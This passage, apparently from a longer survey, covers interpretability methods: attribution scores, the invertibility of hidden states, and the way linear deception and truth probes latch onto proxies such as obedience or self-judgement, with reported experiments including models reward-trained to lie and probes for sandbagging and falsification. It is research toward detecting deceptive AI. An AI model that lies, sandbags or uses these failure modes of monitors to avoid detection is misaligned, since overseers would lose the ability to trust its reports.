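A total of 6 could come from the skin alone ($s = 3$), from the organ alone ($v = 2$) or from a mixture. But in a weighted sum, each input's contribution is its weight times its value, so someone who records $s = 1.5$ and $v = 1$ knows that each input contributed 3. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who work with linear models regularly inspect these products to debug predictions. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, instead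 multiply the weight by the input's difference from a reference value. The two rules agree when the reference is zero.

The residual stream is also a sum. If a probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, a researcher can split that score exactly into the contributions of each attention step and MLP. Convergence alone therefore doesn't cause errors about how much each component contributed.

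On the convergence-projection account, the referred-pain error thus requires three conditions to hold together:

- More than one source drives the same unit, and the unit's response does not distinguish them.
- The reader is limited to that unit, or makes no use of other evidence.
- The reader settles the ambiguity with a default learned from the commoner source.

If the skin and the organ had separate units, their signals would not be confused. If they shared a unit but the reader could see its inputs, the reader could check which input drove it. A reader with no default assumption about the source would be uncertain, which is less dangerous than being confidently wrong.

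Convergence is everywhere in neural networks, so only the other two conditions need to be checked for any readout. A researcher with full access to a model may still condense thousands of activations into one score, and that score is then their only evidence about the source.

### When both inputs would have been enough

Full access does not settle every question about sources. Consider a unit whose output stops rising at 1:

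$$y = \min(1, s + v), \qquad s = v = 1.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes this function to show where common methods fail. Removing the skin signal leaves $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so the output doesn't change. Removing the organ signal doesn't change it either, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If a cause is something the effect would not have happened without, then neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller argues that methods that remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes, although in 2024 nobody had yet shown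 simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. More often, the effects of several causes add up, so each makes a measurable difference.

More recording would not help with the saturated unit, because the reader already knows both inputs, the function and the output. Everything about the event is identifiable in the narrow sense, but "how much did $s$ contribute?" can still mean several things.

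### Four scores and four questions

Four common scores make the question precise in different ways. Let $f$ be the function that the network or unit computes, $x$ the actual input with parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $x'$ a baseline input chosen to represent absence. For the saturated unit, the baseline is $s = v = 0$.

The gradient score is the slope of the output with respect to one part of the input:

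$$G_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient measures whether a very small change in a part would change the output. At $s = v = 1$, the sum is well above the ceiling, so the gradient is 0 for both inputs.

The single-ablation score is the drop in output when one part takes its baseline value and the others, written $x_{-i}$, stay as they are:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}, x'_i).$$

Its question is "would the output have been different without this part alone?" For the saturated unit, this is also 0 for both.

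Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiply it by how far the part has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

This method measures how much of the rise in output would come through each part if all the parts rose together from the baseline. For the saturated unit, the gradient for each input is 1 until the inputs are halfway up, where their sum reaches the ceiling, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

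The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint cost among players. Write $F(S)$ for the output when the parts in a set $S$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With $N$ as the set of all $n$ parts,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big].$$

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, equivalently describe the score as the average change in output when part $i$ is added, taken over all the orders in which the parts could be added one at a time. In the saturated unit, whichever signal is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other changes nothing, so each again gets 0.5.

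The two scores of 0.5 add up to the full rise from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values always have this property, called completeness, while gradients and single ablations generally do not. But two complete methods can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero. If the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller one, because it sets the output all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from zero to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems somewhat subjective.

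| Score | $\min(1, s+v)$ at $s = 1$, $v = 1$ | $\min(s, v)$ at $s = 1$, $v = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Single ablation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All of these numbers are correct. But it is a mistake to use one score to answer a question that requires a different one, for instance by concluding from the zeros in the left-hand column that the organ signal played no part.

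For a unit this small, listing its outputs is better than using any of the scores. The output is 0 with neither signal and 1 with either or both, so each signal is sufficient but neither is necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats this arrangement as an OR gate and proves that tests based only on removal cannot fully recover it. Adding one signal at a time to the baseline would reveal both inputs.

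### Choices behind the scores

Integrated gradients, single ablations and Shapley values all depend on the baseline chosen to represent absent inputs. If the baseline for the saturated unit were $s = 1$, $v = 0$, the output would already be 1, so there would be no rise to divide and all three methods would give both inputs a score of 0. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the baseline by deciding what one wants to measure differences against, which often requires knowledge of the subject.

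Absence can also be defined without a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi examine a version of the Shapley value that averages the model's output over training examples that match the inputs already included. They apply it to a model that returns the square of one input, $b$, and ignores another, $a$. In nearly all the training data, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both are 5. For that case, knowing $a$ alone identifies the example, which raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25. The ignored input therefore gets half the credit for the increase, about 11.25.

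The same thing happened with real data when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, yet this version of the score gave those seven non-zero values, while the baseline version gave them zero. A score from the first version is a legitimate measure of what an input reveals about the output, but taking it as evidence that the model used the input would be a misattribution.

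*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. People often use attribution scores to predict how a model would respond if an input changed a little, such as whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, scores from complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at these predictions unless the user adds further assumptions. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley scores, are both complete and linear.

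The function $f(x) = x(1 - x)$ illustrates the problem with a single input. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, the output is 0 at both points, so completeness forces the score to be 0. But the slope at $x = 1$ is −1, so a small increase in $x$ lowers the output. The saturated unit shows the opposite failure, since an input gets a score of 0.5 even though changing it slightly has no effect on the output. The theorem concerns the worst case, so these scores may still be informative about some real models. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and running the model many times with the relevant input changed.

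*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) proposes the average causal effect, which measures an input's effect across many events instead of one. It compares the average output when an experimenter sets the input to one value with the average when the experimenter sets it to another. If the organ signal is present in half of all events, switching on the skin signal raises the saturated unit's average output from 0.5 to 1, an average effect of 0.5. But in the event where both signals are present, removing the skin signal alone does not change the output.

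Mathematicians have tried to identify one correct score by listing properties that any good method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only methods closely related to integrated gradients satisfy their list. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that this claim was false as stated. The claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes extra demand never lowers the total cost, but a neural network's output can fall as an input rises. They repaired the claim by adding a requirement. The repaired claim justifies only a way of dividing credit among inputs, so a user who wants to know what would happen without one of them needs a different score.

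### When a full hidden state determines the prompt

A language model's hidden state, the vector it computes at a token position, combines information from every token up to that point. Even so, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, October 2025) proves that, for standard models, the function from a prompt to the model's final state at the last token is injective with probability one. Injective means that different prompts always produce different states.

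The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. Random starting weights therefore fall in the zero-volume set with probability zero, and because the number of possible prompts is finite, this holds for all pairs at once. They also show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without any, so training preserves the property.

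The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth components and a finite number of training steps. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

The researchers also looked for collisions in practice by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models. They found none. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of one millionth.

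SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from the model's internal states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for the second, and so on. It recovered all of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. However, it needs the state at every position. The last state alone determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left to future work the problem of recovering the prompt efficiently from that state.

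A unique answer can still be hard to compute. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search method on ten-token prompts and recovered 66.9% of them exactly. A longer search over more candidate tokens raised this to 97.5%, so most of the earlier failures came from the search rather than ambiguity in the states.

The theorem treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions among sampled prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. The size of the state also limits how many prompts it can distinguish. A state made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs about 15 bits, so the state cannot have a different value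 for every possible prompt longer than about 4,400 tokens. Collisions among prompts people would actually write may still be extremely rare.

### Why one score may not determine it

A probe usually reduces the state $h$ to a single score, $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a list of weights. Two prompts with different states get the same score whenever the difference between their states is perpendicular to $w$. With unlimited precision, the score could still separate every prompt, but by differences too small to use. A sixteen-bit score has at most 65,536 values, while a vocabulary of 32,000 allows more than a billion two-token prompts, so on average over 15,000 of those prompts share each value. A monitor that turns the score into an alarm reduces it to two values, on and off.

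Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the state lacks the information. Injectivity means that the state determines the prompt, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output, the list of probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Even if the output determines the prompt, knowing the prompt is not enough to tell which word drove the output. Similarly, knowing all the inputs to the saturated unit doesn't determine how to divide credit between them.

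The theorem also compares prompts only with other prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the operations inside a transformer are not one-to-one for arbitrary inputs, and that models are invertible only when the inputs are restricted. Concept injection breaks that restriction. In the zebra example, adding the pizza vector could have produced a state that no ordinary input produces. A reader that searched for the prompt or picture behind that state could not have found the true source, which was the added vector.

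## When does a probe detect something other than what its label says?

Researchers name a probe's score after the label they trained the probe to predict, but the probe learns only to separate the training examples by that label. On new data, any feature that correlated with the label in the training data can produce the same score.

### Training a linear probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a recipe for deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researcher takes a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and inserts it as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The model processes both replies without generating them, and the researcher records the residual stream at one layer for every token of each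 reply except the last five. Leaving those out hides the end of the statement, so the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true.

Each recorded activation $h$ now has a label, 1 for the deceptive instruction and 0 for the honest one. Logistic regression looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

close to 1 under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 under the honest one. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower a penalty, which is $-\log p$ for a deceptive example and $-\log(1-p)$ for an honest one. To score a new reply, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and averages over the reply's tokens.

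This training data contains no lies. The label shows only which instruction the researcher used, and the method relies on the same difference appearing when a model lies of its own accord. Jayabahu ran a control in which the inserted replies did not answer the question, so none could be false. The probe still told the two instructions apart. Its AUROC was at least 0.989 when the test examples came from the same episodes as the training examples, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the episodes and the wordings were new.

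### Two labels that never disagree in training

Jayabahu's main experiment is a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, from its instructions. A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
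| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials only, because the model should be honest on those trials. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial. A probe for the prescribed answer would therefore get the same training data and end up with the same weights, however many ally trials the researcher collected. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

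On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the positives for one are the negatives for the other. Take any rival trial where the bit is 1 and any where it is 0. If their scores put the pair in the right order for one label, they put it in the wrong order for the other, and a tie counts half for each. Over all pairs, therefore,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

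A probe that looks terrible as a truth detector is automatically an excellent detector of the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial and almost always told allies the truth. On each trial, two randomly chosen letters stood for 0 and 1, so the answer's meaning wasn't tied to a particular output letter. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. If the same probe were scored on whether it detected the answer the model was trained to give, its AUROC would be 0.994.

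Jayabahu then fitted another truth probe on ally and rival trials together, a method called mixed fitting. This probe scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations where the ally-fitted probe had failed.

In four reward-trained models, the ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. This partial overlap is evidence against the possibility that mixed fitting merely flipped the sign of the ally-fitted probe, which would also have ranked rival trials correctly.

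The failure also depends on the layer. In one run, the ally-fitted probe ranked the rival trials perfectly at earlier layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. This is probably because information about the upcoming answer becomes stronger near the output, though Jayabahu did not isolate the cause.

This case meets all three conditions for the referred-pain error: one score responds to two things, the reader looks only at that score, and the reader attributes it to one of them by default. Here the default comes from the name the researcher chose for the probe rather than from experience of the more common source, because truth and the prescribed answer are equally common on ally trials. The shared unit is the probe, which the researcher built, so fitting another probe to the same activations can remove the ambiguity.

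### What mixed fitting leaves uncertain

Mixed fitting used 700 training examples, about twice as many as ally fitting, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result shows that a probe can recover the true bit, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from the extra examples. The method also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

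A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that survives in the activations. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit, for instance by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for an inferred bit the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. This delay is evidence against simple copying. In a repeat experiment, the ally-fitted probe fell to 0.374 at a late layer, but that model lied to rivals on only about 55% of trials. Three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie about an inferred bit failed.

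The ally-fitted probe did not reverse on two reward-trained models, scoring 0.815 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.969 on Mistral-7B. Neither model had learned the game properly. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of their answers were false by chance. Another version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained with different settings, did learn to lie to rivals, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 on it. The AUROCs for the two labels add up to one in every case, so their sum gives no way to predict which label a probe will follow.

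Recovering the bit also does not show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu added the mixed-fitted direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Frozen and refitted probes

To test whether a new prompt changes how a model represents truth, a researcher can fit a new probe under each prompt or use one frozen probe for all of them. Jayabahu compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. The model's weights stayed the same.

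Refitting a probe on each version's ally trials gave AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single probe, fitted on one version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. The low scores from refitted probes therefore do not establish that some wordings inverted the model's representation of truth. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

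The activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes. The usual check, accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, could not have revealed it. But comparing the two probes provides evidence that neither provides alone, much as a second spinal neuron would. Without knowing any of the true answers, a developer could see that the probes ranked the rival trials differently, which would be a reason not to trust either score yet.

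Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. Jayabahu applied frozen, mixed-fitted probes from the stated-bit game to a model that had to infer the bit, and their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted for the new task reached 1.000.

### Which property a probe follows

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, explains how a simple kind of probe comes to follow one property rather than another. Researchers train probes to separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, but the correct answers are usually also the ones the model endorses when asked about them, and the wrong answers are usually the ones it rejects.

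Suppose that being correct shifts the activation by a vector $c$, and being an answer that the model endorses shifts it by a vector $j$. A probe that takes the difference between the average correct, endorsed answer and the average wrong, rejected answer has weights $w = c + j$. Now use it to compare a wrong answer that the model endorses with a correct answer that it rejects. The activations differ by $j - c$ on average, so the scores differ by

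$$(c + j)\cdot(j - c) = \lVert j \rVert^2 - \lVert c \rVert^2.$$

A probe gives the wrong answer a higher score whenever the self-judgement signal is stronger than the correctness signal. Lu usually found this after the early layers in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu also fitted probes using only correctness labels, either on mathematics and tested on questions about films, or the reverse. Even these probes followed self-judgement in all eight tests. Lu kept only confident judgements and questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, so these tests can't measure how often self-judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use.

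Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other properties that accompany truth. In one test, the prompt is "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The probe then scores "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

In another test, models played 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the easier version, true replies follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow the character prompt, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the harder version, both replies follow the character prompt. The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A high AUROC means the probe ranked true replies above false ones.

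| What the training data contrasted | Characters, easier version | Characters, harder version | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
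| True and false statements, some after an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the formatting test, which suggests they respond to obedience. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on a test of whether probes track a character's beliefs.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the instructions require the wrong answer, and both possible answers appear, labelled by whether they are true. As in mixed fitting, the true answer is therefore not always the prescribed one. Apart from one added subject, these questions are the only difference from the training data in the row above, so they probably explain most of the rise from 0.105 to 1.000.

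But obedience can't fully explain the failures with characters. In the harder version, the true reply is also the disobedient one, yet two of the probes that failed the formatting test scored about 0.9. On Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, the "Did you lie?" probe from *Did you lie?* (2026) passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for competing properties but scored 0.171 with characters. Some other property must also be affecting these scores, and separating out the competing properties that researchers have thought of does not rule out others.

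These probes fit the referred-pain pattern more closely than Jayabahu's game does. A model usually endorses correct answers, and honest replies usually follow instructions, so taking the probe's label at face value is usually right. It fails in unusual cases, which are often the ones a lie detector is needed for.

### Honest replies that set off deception probes

*Position* tested two deception probes on honest replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained one on the honest and dishonest instructions described above and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Both gave false alarms on 87% to 100% of replies when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. The rate was below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien new to Earth.

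The low false-alarm rates for translation and paraphrase are evidence for the probes, because those replies repeated the deceptive content. The alien's replies are weaker evidence. In the example *Position* gives, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a probe that responded to falsehood would not flag the reply either. The two probes differed most on the replies of a medieval peasant, where the role-play probe gave false alarms on 96% and the instruction probe on 4%. Both probes had the same label, but they had learned to detect different things from their training contrasts.

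Whether such an alarm is false depends on the definition of deception. *Position* counts the peasant's sincere errors as honest. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false claims as lies, because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety, since a false claim can harm a user whatever produced it. A probe that fired on both characters would be wrong under the first definition and right under the second, so a label such as "deception" is incomplete until its developers say which definition they mean.

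Falsehood, play-acting and an intent to deceive can all raise a deception probe's score, and a monitor that uses only the score will report deception whichever one raised it. The evidence needed to tell them apart is often easy to get. For example, the prompt "Let's play Wrong Answers Only!" would explain why the reply was false.

Natarajan and colleagues traced much of the problem to the wording of the training instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

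They conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. In their figures, changing the instructions does change what the probe learns, but the same would happen with a probe that had learned to recognise play-acting. The probes also raise alarms on sarcasm and recital, so it is doubtful that they detect intent.

One of their own examples suggests that the probe tracks obedience instead. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay facts to protect the company. When asked whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, it truthfully says yes, which fails to protect the company, and the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. On the question set this example comes from, the standard probe's AUROC was only 0.374, while a probe trained on instructions about lying under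 pressure reached 0.697.

More specific probes generally helped, but by a smaller margin. Over ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 for the standard probe and 0.721 for the best single alternative. Choosing the best probe for each dataset in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. On artificial data where the type of deception was known beforehand, the probe designed for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

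Poor results can also come from faulty test labels. *Did you lie?* adds evidence for an earlier warning that models trained to lie for these tests may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If a model doesn't believe the true answer, a lie detector may be correct not to flag its false one.

### Concept vectors trained without the concept

Researchers often call the direction of a probe's weights a concept activation vector, assuming it represents the concept in the label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this assumption for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image classifier.

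For the concept "horse", researchers trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one. They used these 50 mistakes as the "horse" images for training a new probe, so none of the images labelled "horse" in its training data contained a horse.

Across all concepts, probes trained on mistakes identified the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

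Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of an ordinary probe's success comes from things that accompany the object, such as roads for cars or pasture for horses. Their experiment probably overestimates this effect, because the ordinary probe's outputs determined which images were used to train the second probe. Anything the ordinary probe had learned about horses themselves could therefore affect the choice of images. For example, an animal that looks somewhat like a horse would be more likely to be included.

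Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that lacked the object lowered the accuracy of ordinary probes from 83% to 55%. The odd appearance of the edited images may explain some of this drop, but accuracy fell much less, from 63% to 59%, for probes trained to respond only where the object is. Most of the drop in ordinary probes therefore seems to come from their reliance on the backgrounds.

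A probe labeled "horse" may instead respond to pasture. Such a probe does well on ordinary photographs, but it misses a horse at the beach and gives a false positive on an empty field. Of the cases in this section, this one most resembles the brain's supposed default in referred pain, because pasture is linked to "horse" only by how often the two occur together. The reader can check for this error because the image is available and attribution methods can show which parts of it raised the score.

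### Evidence in favour of probes

Probes sometimes work well on kinds of deception absent from their training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts with honest and dishonest instructions, and it reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests such as concealing insider trading. This is hard to explain if the probe had learned only the wording of the instructions. But success on new tasks doesn't establish what a probe detects. In Lu's experiments, the signal for self-judgement carried over reliably from one subject to another, while the signal for correctness did not.

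*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed records of the agents' actions. The probe therefore detected something that GLM-4.7-Flash represents when it processes text about falsification, and can't have measured Gemini's intentions directly. It is still useful for auditing behaviour. It detected 56.8% of falsification cases when the threshold was set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

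When a probe fails on new data, the activations often still contain the information it needed. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). Probes trained on examples from those tests scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

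They then split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for the few that worked best on each new test. Probes trained on role-play but restricted to about 8 to 15 of these components performed nearly as well as probes trained on the tests themselves. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily were generally not the useful ones.

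That search needed labelled examples from the new tests. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and judge whether it would apply beyond the training data. Using only the components it rated highest raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Discarding components specific to the training data can therefore fix part of the failure before anyone has examples of the new kind of deception.

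The source of a probe's signal matters less when its label describes the text itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes worked well alongside ordinary text classifiers for detecting attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks. These probes monitored what users sent, so a reviewer could check an alarm against the request. Both the probes and the language models that the researchers used as classifiers still had trouble when the kind of data changed.

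## Can a model tell where its own internal signals came from?

Researchers can also ask a model what is happening inside it, but the answer is hard to check. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything inside the model. To check the answer, researchers need a case where they already know the signal and its source, which concept injection provides.

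### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the method on Anthropic's Claude models. To find a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer just before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average of the same measurement for other words:

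$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common.

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model read the question and wrote its answer, Lindsey added the vector at each token position $t$,

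$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Nothing in the text mentioned bread.

To succeed, the model had to report detecting a thought, name the right concept and stay coherent. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. They never reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

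Models usually failed to detect weak injections. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections sometimes caused a different failure, in which the model made claims about the outside world. When injected with the vector for "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust.

To answer fully correctly, a model must therefore detect a disturbance, name its content and name its source. A person with referred pain can do the first two but gets the source wrong.

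### Detecting a disturbance without naming it

A model can appear to detect injected concepts when it has only become more likely to say "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether it had noticed. After correction for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3%. But the same injections shifted the model just as far toward "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a bias toward "yes". Lindsey ran the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found no such bias.

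Even when a model really detects an injected concept, it may not be able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, at the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named the concept correctly in only 13.9%. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald argue that wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept if the model had partial access to it, but the guesses were mostly common, concrete words.

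They also found that some changes affected how often the model named the injected concept more than how often it detected the injection. In one experiment, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but when the concept was injected at later layers, the model mentioned it much less often. Correct names tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones.

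Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and works out the content by other means, mainly because continued injection makes the concept's name more likely. The experiments support the view that detection and naming are separate. The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this, since they come only from trials in which the content did not get through. Correct names might still draw on the signal that supports detection. Some of the detection is also doubtful. When asked whether a researcher had made it feel as though it had hands, Qwen said it had that feeling on 29% of trials at one of the settings where it did best.

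### Seen or thought?

Lindsey injected a concept into models while they read an unrelated sentence, to test whether they could keep the concept separate from their input. In one version, the model had to say what word it was thinking about, and in another it had to copy the sentence. All the models performed well above chance on both. But each question specified which source to report on, so the model never had to identify where the concept came from.

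In cognitive psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to distinguish what one has perceived from what one has generated internally. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested a version of it in six vision-language models, using 150 easily pictured concepts. In a single answer, the model had to name the main object it saw, say whether anyone had injected a thought, and name that thought. The prompt explained that an injected thought was separate from the image. To succeed, the model had to report the injection and name the concept without also listing it as the object in view.

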